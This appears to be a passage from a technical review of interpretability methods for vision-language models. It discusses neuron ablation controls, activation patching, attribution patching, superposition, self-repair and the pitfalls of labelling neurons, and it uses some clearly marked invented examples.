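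One result from HONES is hard to reconcile with the collapse. When Wang and colleagues masked the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, captioning got worse by only 11.9%. This set should include the five neurons that Lu and colleagues found by ranking activations in the same model. The two teams may have masked different token positions, and Lu and colleagues measured the input to the activation function, not its output. Running both procedures in the same code would show which difference matters.

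### Why random neurons are a weak control

A control should show what would happen if the selected neurons had no special connection with the concept. Random neurons can't show this because they differ from the selected ones in too many other ways.

The most important difference is how active the neurons are. Zeroing a neuron removes a vector of length |A| · ‖w_out‖ from the residual stream, which is almost nothing if the activation is already near zero. The selected neurons are usually active, so removing them disturbs the model more, even if they have nothing to do with the word.

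Random samples also rarely include any of the few critical neurons. A random 1% of LLaVA's neurons has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five, and practically no chance of including all of them. A selection method that favours high activations or large gradients is much more likely to pick them up. If it does, the comparison would show a large difference because one set contains neurons the model needs for any text.

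A small effect from removing random neurons shows that the model can lose that many neurons with little harm, but not that the selected neurons are tied to a concept.

### Controls that test for a concept

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a more selective control in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, although they tested multiple-choice answers, not captions. They used English questions about pictures from 25 cultural groups. They selected neurons for each culture with half of the questions, then used the other half to measure how removing 1% of the neurons affected answers to questions about that culture and about all the others.

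Their best selection method scores each neuron by taking how often it is active for each culture and subtracting the second-highest rate from the highest. A neuron scores well only if it is active much more often for one culture than for any other. The table compares this method with one that selects neurons whose activity is unevenly spread across cultures, and gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

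| Model | Neurons removed | Same culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | largest gap between top two cultures | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | random | −0.19 | no separate figure |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | uneven activity | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | random | −0.50 | no separate figure |

The comparison with other cultures shows that only the first selection method found neurons for particular cultures. In LLaVA, the neurons with uneven activity matter equally for all cultures. With only the random control, both methods would have seemed to find neurons for particular cultures.

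Zhao and colleagues also removed the neurons that were most often active. This changed between 17% and 24% of the answers in the three models they tested, whether or not the questions were about the culture used to select the neurons. Removing random neurons changed between 5% and 7%. Removing very active neurons therefore has a large effect even though they aren't selective, which makes them a much stricter baseline than random neurons.

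In a captioning experiment, the first improvement would be to match each selected neuron with an equally active one from the same layer that has a low attribution score for the target word. Removing this partner should subtract a vector of about the same length at the same token positions. If removing the partners damages the caption just as much, the effect comes from the size of the disturbance.

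A second control uses the top neurons for another object in the same image. For the caption "a dog next to a bicycle", researchers would remove the top neurons for "dog" and measure the probabilities of both nouns, then repeat this with the top neurons for "bicycle". The table shows an invented result that would support the idea that each set has a role specific to its own object.

| Neurons removed | Fall in probability of "dog" | Fall in probability of "bicycle" |
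|---|---|---|
| Top neurons for "dog" | 80% | 10% |
| Top neurons for "bicycle" | 15% | 75% |

Both rows are necessary. The first row alone can't rule out that "dog" is the word that would disappear first after any disturbance. Using one image keeps the scene, the prompt and the general demands of captioning the same, so neurons that help with every caption would affect both nouns. The objects should not be too similar, because a neuron that responds to animals could affect both "dog" and "cat". Researchers should also keep the words before each noun fixed. Otherwise a change to "dog" could alter "bicycle", because the language model predicts each word from the words before it.

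The same set of neurons should then go through two more checks. After they are removed, the model should still be able to continue ordinary text without a picture, a check that the five critical neurons in LLaVA would fail. Its captions of pictures without a dog should also stay the same. Of the removal and noise experiments on captions described above, only Sato and Takagi's systematically measured whether the model could still name other objects. They tested this in other pictures, with noise far outside the neurons' normal range.

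## Activation patching: moving activations between images

Ablation tests whether a model needs a neuron, but not what information the neuron's activation carries. For example, removing the five critical neurons in LLaVA makes the word "dog" disappear, although they have nothing to do with dogs. Researchers use activation patching to test what information an activation carries. They run the model on two similar images, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the output moves towards the word for the first image.

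Copying an activation that is the same for both images changes nothing, so the choice of inputs determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with the text "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model carry information about the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence shows which parts carry information about the language.

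The same choice arises with images. The table shows what would happen to three invented neurons when a model captions a picture of a dog on a sofa.

| Neuron | Ablation | Patching with a cat image | Patching with a vase image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for dogs | "dog" becomes less likely | output changes | output changes |
| Active for all animals | "dog" becomes less likely | no change | output changes |
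| Equally active for every image, needed for any text | "dog" becomes less likely | no change | no change |

### One activation, step by step

Suppose researchers have a photograph of a dog on a sofa and an edited copy with a cat of the same size in the same place. They give the model each image with the words "A picture of a" and compare the logits of "dog" and "cat" at the last position. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

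1. In the clean run, the model processes the dog image. The researchers save its activations and record the logit difference, which is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the cat image, and the researchers record the logit difference again. "Corrupted" is only the usual name, since nothing is wrong with the cat image.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the cat image again, but the researchers replace one neuron's activation at one position with the value saved from the dog image. The later layers then run as usual.

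The third step adds (A_dog − A_cat) w_out to the residual stream at that position. If the activation is 3 for the dog and 1 for the cat, the patch adds twice the neuron's output vector. For a gated neuron, A has to be the product of the two factors.

Zhang and Nanda divide the change in the logit difference by the gap between the first two runs. This gives the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

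If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the recovered fraction is (0 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 20%. A negative fraction means the patch pushed the model further towards "cat".

Measuring the effect in probabilities would give a different result. Counting only these two words, the patch raises the probability of "dog" from 27% to 50%, which is 32% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. If other patches had already brought the logit difference to 3, the same increase of one would raise the probability from 95% to 98%, only 4% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences partly for this reason. They also advise against checking only whether the top word changes, because this can miss a neuron that makes a real but partial contribution.

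The logit difference has its own weakness. A patch that destroyed all information about the animal would also give a value of 0, because it would leave both words equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. A patch that carries information about the dog should raise the logit for "dog", not just lower the logit for "cat".

The two inputs also have to line up. If the dog and the cat cover different patches, the researchers may copy an activation from the dog's ear to a patch that shows the sofa. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses images of 768 by 768 pixels so that both runs have the same number of tokens. Another precaution, described in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), is to use each image once as the clean input and once as the corrupted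 one. Otherwise, a component that always favours "dog" could appear to carry information about the picture.

### Restoring the word or breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. In the reverse procedure, called noising, researchers copy an activation from the cat image into the run on the dog image and measure how much the logit difference falls. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

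A neuron can affect the caption when denoised but not when noised, or the reverse. Suppose two neurons respond to dogs, and a later layer promotes "dog" if either is active. Denoising either neuron alone restores the word, but noising either alone has no effect, because the other still has its dog value. If the later layer promotes "dog" only when both are active, noising either one removes the word, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

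Self-repair is similar to the first case. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts of a model made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Noising would then show only the remaining 30%.

Denoising can also overstate a late neuron's role. By the time such a neuron acts at the final position, earlier layers have already identified the dog and moved that information there, so the neuron's saved activation reflects their output. Copying it could recover much of the logit difference even if the neuron only turns an existing representation of a dog into the word. Researchers can separate these roles with path patching, which lets a copied activation affect only one chosen later component.

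### Finding two images that differ in one thing

In text, researchers can replace "Colosseum" with "Louvre" and change nothing else. Images are harder to change so precisely, and the earliest work on captioning-type models used random noise instead. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, a model that brings image information into its text layers through separate cross-attention layers. They asked it about colours in photographs, added noise to all 577 vectors from the image encoder, and then restored the output of one layer at one token at a time.

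On average over 200 examples, the only layers with a large effect were the last of the 12 in the part that reads the question and the last three in the part that writes the answer. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until those layers, or that the last layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones.

Another possible cause is the noise itself, which can push activations outside their normal range. The patched run may then show how the model recovers from damage instead of how it uses an image. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in text models. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a related word swapped in. In GPT-2 small, noise largely erased the normal attention pattern of one early head, and the head then seemed to hurt performance on a task it normally helps with.

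Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, used matched photographs instead of noise, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. They patched whole feed-forward and attention blocks, and later single attention heads, in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the last feed-forward layers had a notable effect when they used noise, but the middle layers also mattered when they used matched photographs.

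Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the second result more reliable partly because other studies have also found middle layers important. This comes close to choosing a method because it gives the expected answer. A separate test in BLIP provides better support. They used an image generator to change one part of a picture, for example putting a man on a chair instead of on sand, and these pairs gave results very similar to those from the matched photographs.

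Neither kind of pair isolates one feature. A photograph of a puppy and one of a goat also differ in pose, light and background. If fences make the model expect a goat, a neuron that responds to a fence could recover part of the difference between "puppy" and "goat". Editing keeps the background fixed but can leave traces, such as the extra fingers on a hand that Golovanevsky and colleagues mention. The painted-out photographs that Sato and Takagi used to select neurons could also contain such traces. Even a perfect edit from dog to cat changes the ears, muzzle and fur together, so a successful patch doesn't show which of these the activation represents.

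One remedy is to take the activation from an unrelated image that shares only the feature of interest. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tries this on a small scale, in a task where Qwen2.5-VL-3B counts things in a picture. The main experiment uses 197 pairs of normal and altered images and replaces the whole residual stream at the last position of the prompt, one layer at a time. For 12 pairs, the paper repeats this with an unrelated image matched on prompt, topic and both counts. If the unrelated image has the same effect, the patch is more likely to carry the count than a trace of the editing. For "dog", the equivalent is copying the activation from a photo of a different dog in a different room.

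More recent papers use different methods. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits an object, an attribute or a relation in the image and then patches attention or feed-forward blocks. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still adds noise to all image tokens, enough to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restores one component at a time.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) patches a whole layer's activations between paired images, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Replacing only the text tokens flipped at most 2% of answers in any of nine models. Replacing only the image tokens kept almost the whole effect in the LLaVA models and 70% of it in Qwen2-VL. The colour information was therefore still mostly at the image positions at the layers tested. This narrows down where to look for neurons that carry it, but a layer has thousands of neurons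 at each position.

### When the question changes instead of the image

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried adding noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens, but restoring activations could hardly undo the damage, so they changed the question instead. For example, in a question about which city the building in a picture of the Space Needle is in, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the image to answer. They then restored the original activations of feed-forward or attention blocks, usually in three neighbouring layers at once, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

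In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward blocks in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects. In Vicuna, the text model LLaVA is based on, layers 4 to 7 mattered most for similar questions about named things. Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves stored facts in earlier layers than Vicuna does.

This result is limited evidence about captioning. The two runs differ in the words of the question, so the restored blocks may carry the meaning of "this building" rather than anything the model has recognised in the picture. Early layers could plausibly do this because they process the words first. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same method identified later layers in Vicuna. Still, the experiment doesn't test whether the restored blocks distinguish the Space Needle from another tower.

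*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also keeps the image fixed and changes the prompt. It compares prompts that tell the model to rely on the image with prompts that tell it to rely on prior knowledge. The comparison helps find the components that determine which source the model uses.

Golovanevsky and colleagues patched between different images, but their questions named both possible answers, such as whether a person was happy or angry. In BLIP, they patched attention heads at the token for the correct answer. One head, which linked words in the question to the matching parts of the image, was important in all three of their datasets. A model that writes a caption has no options to compare with the image, so it may use other components to produce "puppy".

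### Testing millions of activations

Every patch requires another run of the model, so testing all of GPT-J's neuron activations on a captioning prompt would take about 91 million runs for one pair of images. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter text model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For denoising, the estimated change in the logit difference is

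(A_dog − A_cat) · ∂LD/∂A

where LD is the logit difference and the derivative comes from the run on the cat image. If a neuron's activation is 4 for the dog and 0.5 for the cat, and the derivative is 0.3, the estimate is 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05. With the gap of 5 from the earlier example, this is a recovered fraction of 21%. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every neuron at every position.

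The formula resembles Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient score, but it gives zero to any neuron that is equally active for both images or raises all nouns equally.

The estimate still assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can make an important component look unimportant. The first, which also affects the gradient score, occurs when a later part of the network is in a flat region, where small changes have no effect but a large one would. For instance, a later neuron that is switched off for the cat image might become active if it received the full signal from the dog image.

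The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the two effects cancel and the neuron scores zero.

To reduce cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. In Pythia-12B, a text model, this greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that the basic estimate had missed. They also recompute attention weights exactly for some parts of the attention layers. After the ranking, they actually patch the top candidates. This removes neurons with inflated estimates but can't recover any that the ranking missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining neurons to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

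### The closest study to single-neuron patching

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied a gradient estimate to individual feed-forward neurons in the vision-language models Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each model five tasks with one-word answers, including counting objects and naming the country a landmark is in. Each task had an image version and a text version.

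For each input, they randomly chose another input with a different answer. They then scored every attention head and neuron, separately at each position, by the change in its activation between the two inputs times the gradient, averaged over five steps as in integrated gradients. They kept the smallest set of top-scoring components, called a circuit, that preserved over 80% of the difference between the right answer and the other input's answer.

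To measure this, they ran the model on the original input and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the other input. The real patching therefore changed very large groups of components at once. Circuits for the image versions contained 15% of all components on average, and the smallest contained 3%. This is good evidence that a circuit's components are together enough for the task, but it doesn't show the effect of any one neuron.

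The circuits also give some evidence about whether individual neurons process both images and text. Nikankin and colleagues measured the overlap between the image and text circuits on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match. The overlap was near 0% at the positions that held the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model gives its answer. These figures average the overlap for neurons with the overlap for attention heads, so they don't measure neurons alone.

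Circuits that share few components can still do the same thing. The researchers swapped components between the image circuit and the text circuit. Performance stayed high when they swapped the components for the question or the answer, but fell to the level of random components when they swapped those at the positions of the image and its text equivalent. The models therefore seem to have many interchangeable components for producing an answer, but to process an image quite differently from a text with the same content.

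### Moving activations between layers

Some patching experiments move activations between layers rather than between images. Nikankin and colleagues copied the image tokens' states from later layers back into earlier ones, so the model had more layers left to use the processed image. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between the image and text versions. They chose the best layers for each model and task, so the gain may be somewhat larger than it would be with layers fixed in advance.

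In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag and colleagues moved states in the opposite direction. Putting early image-token states into PaliGemma's last layers barely changed the output, but doing the same with the text tokens changed it completely. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.20 for the image tokens and 34.23 for the text tokens. The text tokens include the position where the model predicts the next word, which makes the gap less surprising. Replacing that position's state in the last layers discards nearly all the computation behind the prediction.

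They also removed the attention heads that attended most to the image, and had another model, Gemma-3-12B, judge the results.

| Heads removed | Captions judged accurate | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Most of the experiments used only 100 to 200 images, so the small drops after ablating 5 and 10 heads could be chance, but the 17-point drop after ablating 20 probably isn't. The captions depend on these heads more than the answers do, perhaps because the model can often guess an answer from the question. The ablation shows that captioning needs these heads, but it doesn't show which information they carry or which neurons wrote that information at the image positions.

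### Single neurons during captioning

The table lists the unit in each of the main patching experiments.

| Study | Task | Unit patched |
|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | questions about colour | output of one layer at one token |
| Basu and colleagues | factual questions | feed-forward or attention blocks, often three layers at once |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | choice between two options | feed-forward blocks, attention blocks and single heads |
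| Nikankin and colleagues | one-word answers | large sets of heads and neurons |
| *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* | directions between objects | single attention heads |
| *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* | questions about colour and similar attributes | whole layer |
| *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* | counting | residual stream at the last position |
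| Shanbhag and colleagues | images with captions or questions | residual stream of all image or text tokens |

None of these studies patches single feed-forward neurons between images while a model writes a caption, and no other published study is known to have done so. One reason is that patching units one by one takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues designed HONES partly to avoid doing that. Short answers are also easier to work with than captions, because the two runs share every word up to the answer.

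Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They could start with 200 photographs of dogs and edit each one to show a cat of the same size in the same place. They would keep the pairs where, after "A picture of a", the model gives "dog" a higher probability than "cat" for the original photograph and a lower one for the edited version.

The researchers would use attribution patching on half of the pairs to rank all neurons, both at the image tokens and at the last position. On the other half, they would patch the top 500 combinations of neuron and position one at a time, in both directions. With 100 pairs, this would take 100,000 patched runs, about a thousandth of the number needed to test every activation in GPT-J for a single pair.

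As with ablation, each selected neuron needs a matched control neuron in the same layer. The control's contribution should change by about the same amount between the two images, but its estimated effect should be low. Patching in activations from unrelated dog photographs would test whether the selected neuron carries information about dogs or a trace of the edit. For neurons at the image tokens, researchers would have to match the parts of the two dogs or copy the neuron's average activation over the animal. Patching between images that differ only in the sofa should leave the logits of "dog" and "cat" almost unchanged.

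Finally, the researchers would let the model finish the caption after the patch. Suppose it normally describes the edited image as "a cat on a red sofa". If copying one neuron's activation at the image tokens changed this to "a dog on a red sofa", and had the same effect in most pairs, that neuron would carry the information that separates the two captions. If each neuron recovered less than 1% of the logit difference, the researchers could patch the top 10, 100 and 1,000 together to find how many the model needs to tell a dog from a cat.

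## Why a single neuron may be the wrong unit of explanation

Patching or removing neurons one at a time is informative only if single neurons have roles that people can identify. Many researchers doubt that they do, because of how networks store concepts, how networks react to damage and how people label neurons. Much of the evidence comes from text-only models, but captioning systems contain language models of the same kind.

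### More concepts than neurons

A model probably has to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons. It can do this if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons instead of a single one, an arrangement called superposition.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each concept corresponds to a pair of active neurons. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts.

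| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| horse | 1 and 2 |
| church | 3 and 4 |
| pizza | 1 and 3 |
| boat | 2 and 4 |
| kite | 1 and 4 |
| owl | 2 and 3 |

However, different combinations of concepts can activate the same neurons. A horse outside a church activates all four, and so does a pizza on a boat. The arrangement works only if few of the concepts occur together, which is true of most things a model has to represent.

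Every neuron in this layer is polysemantic. Neuron 1, for example, is active for horses, pizzas and kites. If horses activate it slightly more than pizzas or kites do, its top 25 examples may all show horses, and a researcher who looks only at those will label it a horse neuron.

There is good evidence that many neurons are polysemantic, including the LLaVA neuron for both doughnuts and carrots and some of the CLIP units that Goh and colleagues sampled. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 feed-forward neurons from the text model GPT-2 XL, choosing ones whose GPT-4-written labels had scored especially well. The labels covered only half of the text strings that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any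 activation above zero as a response, so some of the responses that the labels missed may be weak.

Training may not push each neuron to match something people have a word for. Doughnuts and carrots are both food, for example, so one neuron might respond to a property they share. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, therefore don't prove that a model has too few neurons to represent each concept separately.

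Polysemanticity undermines the general label "horse neuron" more than it undermines a claim about one caption, because a neuron with several roles may have only one of them in a given picture. If a neuron is active on a photograph of a horse, removing it still measures what it contributes to that caption.

### Two neurons for one word

Suppose neurons P and Q both respond to horses, and each has an activation of 3. The table compares two ways they might affect the logit of "horse". In the first, their contributions add up, and in the second, a later layer passes on only the larger activation.

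| Neurons removed | Logit if contributions add up | Logit if only the larger counts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 3 |
| P | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 3 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude from the last column that neither matters, although the word depends entirely on the pair. In the middle column, removing one neuron lowers the logit, but the caption may stay the same. For example, if "cow" has a logit of 2, the model still outputs "horse" until both neurons are removed.

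Removing both neurons solves the problem only if researchers know which neurons can each produce the same word. A shortlist of 1,000 neurons contains almost 500,000 pairs, and a word may have more than two such neurons.

P and Q are redundant before anyone intervenes. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their output when researchers remove an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example that could involve feed-forward neurons. An early component raises a logit by 1, and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the early one's role.

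Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They asked four text models whether statements were true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron, they moved its activation in steps from its normal value to its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later units contributed to the right answer. On a scale λ that runs from 1 for the normal value to −1 for the opposite one, the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line:

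E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it depends on the earlier neuron. If own is 0 and γ is −2, the unit lowers the right answer's score by 2 in normal operation, has no effect on it at the midpoint, and raises it by 2 at the other end. If a unit switched on only after damage, its effect would instead stay flat and then rise.

Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted to three steps predicted two steps in between, with an R² of .65 to .91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of opposing units may not be as high among other neurons. The experiment also covered only one task, which did not involve images.

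Ordinary ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to an average, amounts to using a different scale λ for each prompt and neuron. Two ablations that look identical can therefore remove very different amounts of the signal.

Opposing neurons are also hard to label. *The Hydra Effect* points out that they may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. Like depletion neurons, they could be mistaken for detectors on a heatmap.

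Redundancy and self-repair are stronger arguments against ablating one neuron at a time than against using neurons as the unit of explanation. To account for both, researchers can ablate groups of neurons, patch activations in both directions, and measure logits as well as captions. They would need the same precautions with any other unit.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

If a caption depends on the sum of many small contributions, even a perfect description of one neuron explains very little of it. Schwettmann and colleagues usually had to remove hundreds or thousands of neurons before the main noun disappeared from GPT-J's captions. Huang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL when they patched neuron activations between texts that differed in a number, a verb or a place. Patching a single neuron was not enough in any task they tested. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons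 whose activity best matched the concept produced 80% of the effect.

One alternative is to describe a concept as a graded set, in which some neurons are more central than others. Wang and colleagues do this in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (they are a different team from the one behind HONES). Their method has four steps:

1. Generate pictures of a concept with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose attention also indicates which parts of the picture show the concept.
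2. Have the captioning model describe each picture, then replace the patches that show the concept with random noise in the image encoder and repeat.
3. Compare each neuron's average activation over the words of the two captions, and list the 100 neurons with the largest drop for each picture.
4. Give each listed neuron a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

μ = normalised (c · s)

Here c is the share of pictures for which the neuron made the list, and s is the square root of its average drop on those pictures. Before normalisation, a neuron that made the list for 90% of pictures with an average drop of 4 would score 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while one that made it for 10% with an average drop of 9 would score 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The method therefore favours neurons that respond reliably over those that respond strongly but rarely.

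With a cut-off at the top 20% of membership values, the sets for 80 kinds of object contained an average of 601 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of those studied) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%). The cut-off partly determines these numbers, so they don't show how many neurons a concept needs. But if 601 is a fifth of the candidates, about 3,000 neurons were among the most responsive for at least one picture of the same kind of object, so the most responsive neurons must vary a lot between pictures.

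Some of this variation may come from the text. In one example, masking the dog changed the caption from "a dog swimming in the water" to "water with ripples." A neuron that responds to the written word "dog" would also show a drop, since the second caption doesn't contain that word.

Setting the selected neurons and others selected for question words to zero lowered LLaVA-NeXT's performance on questions about COCO pictures by around 10%. Together they made up less than 1% of all neurons, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. There is less evidence that the degree of membership matters. Amplifying the object neurons in proportion to their membership raised accuracy from 64.51% to 64.59%, while giving them all a membership of one half lowered it to 64.36%.

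Ahmad and colleagues provide the best counterexample to the view that concepts are always spread across many neurons. In Llama-3-8B, setting a single feed-forward neuron to the value it takes for the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right answer. In the other three models, doing the same to two neurons removed 54% to 57%. No one has shown nearly as large an effect for a single neuron in captioning. The models still preferred the right answer on average, so other parts must supply the rest of that preference.

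### How far visual concepts spread across layers

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) measured how concepts are spread across layers rather than neurons. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last position. They added this vector to one layer at a time while the model processed other inputs, and recorded how often the model then named the concept.

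Their measure of spread is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. It is close to 0 if a few layers produce nearly all the effect, and 1 if every layer produces the same effect. The table gives averages over six models.

| Kind of concept | Highest success rate | Spread of success rate | Spread of effect on the word's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, such as a cat | .587 | .071 | .932 |
| Visual styles, such as cartoon | .257 | .338 | .965 |
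| Emotions, such as happiness | .754 | .341 | .899 |
| Abstract concepts, such as justice | .253 | .429 | .942 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that models store entities in particular layers and abstract concepts across the whole network. The success rates support this, but the effects on the logit don't, since they are spread almost evenly across layers for all four kinds. A cat vector seems to affect the score of "cat" from nearly any layer, but makes the model write the word from only a few.

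A concept confined to one layer can still depend on many neurons, because the vector that represents it can be the sum of thousands of neurons' outputs. These results therefore don't show whether any single neuron represents "cat".

Deng and colleagues also subtracted entity vectors from the residual stream. The models then mentioned the entity much less often, especially when the subtraction was made in a deep layer. Yet the measured effect on the word's logit rose to between 10⁶ and 10⁸. They interpret this increase as compensation, in which the model attends more to the picture to recover the missing concept.

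They inferred this mechanism from the output, and the numbers are puzzling. Ordinary logits rarely exceed a few dozen, so the measure is probably a ratio. It is also unclear why a model would not produce a word whose score had risen so much, unless the scores of other words had risen too. Recording the logits of unrelated words would test this, and blocking attention to the object's patches would test whether the compensation comes from the picture.

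### Labels that fit only one dataset

A label can describe a neuron's top examples perfectly and still be wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, give an example from the text model BERT. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates. In novels, they were about characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

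These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the 25 neurons the team examined. They also found one for 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes from one dataset to another. A readable set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role, since the top examples for a random direction are often readable too.

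Numerical scores can be just as misleading. The GPT-4 labels that Huang and colleagues tested had originally been scored on ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000", but its label is "2000 and 2001". Five random texts will almost never contain "2001", so the label can get a perfect score. In Huang and colleagues' test, neurons were active for only 64% of strings that fitted their labels. The original scores were all high and almost uncorrelated with the new ones (−0.1). When the team used the labels to choose neurons for patching, most of the chosen neurons did about as well as random ones.

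*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why some scores fail. Its example is a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | .67 | 1 | .67 |
| cat | .33 | 1 | .33 |
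| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | .5 | .5 |

The first score doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU identifies the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones. Five scores reliably got worse in both cases: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Checking only the inputs that strongly activate a neuron failed the test.

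Xu and colleagues used correlation, a sound measure, to test GPT-4o's descriptions of LLaVA's neurons, but they calculated it only on pairs from each neuron's top 20. If all those pictures showed horses, "animal" would predict the active patches as well as "horse" would. Much of the work on captioning neurons also relies on COCO photographs, so a label might fail on drawings, charts or medical scans.

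The best reply comes from *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons tied to one particular next word. These neurons are more likely to behave consistently because their link to the word comes from the output vector rather than a chosen set of examples. The paper also used prompts from at least two sources for each neuron, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

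Changing the unit of explanation doesn't solve the problem. In BERT, random directions produced the illusion as often as individual coordinates did, and researchers usually label sparse features from top examples too.

### The case for neurons

Neurons have practical advantages over any unit that researchers construct. They are part of the model itself, so an explanation based on them doesn't depend on how well a second network approximates the model. They require no extra training, and researchers can edit their weights directly.

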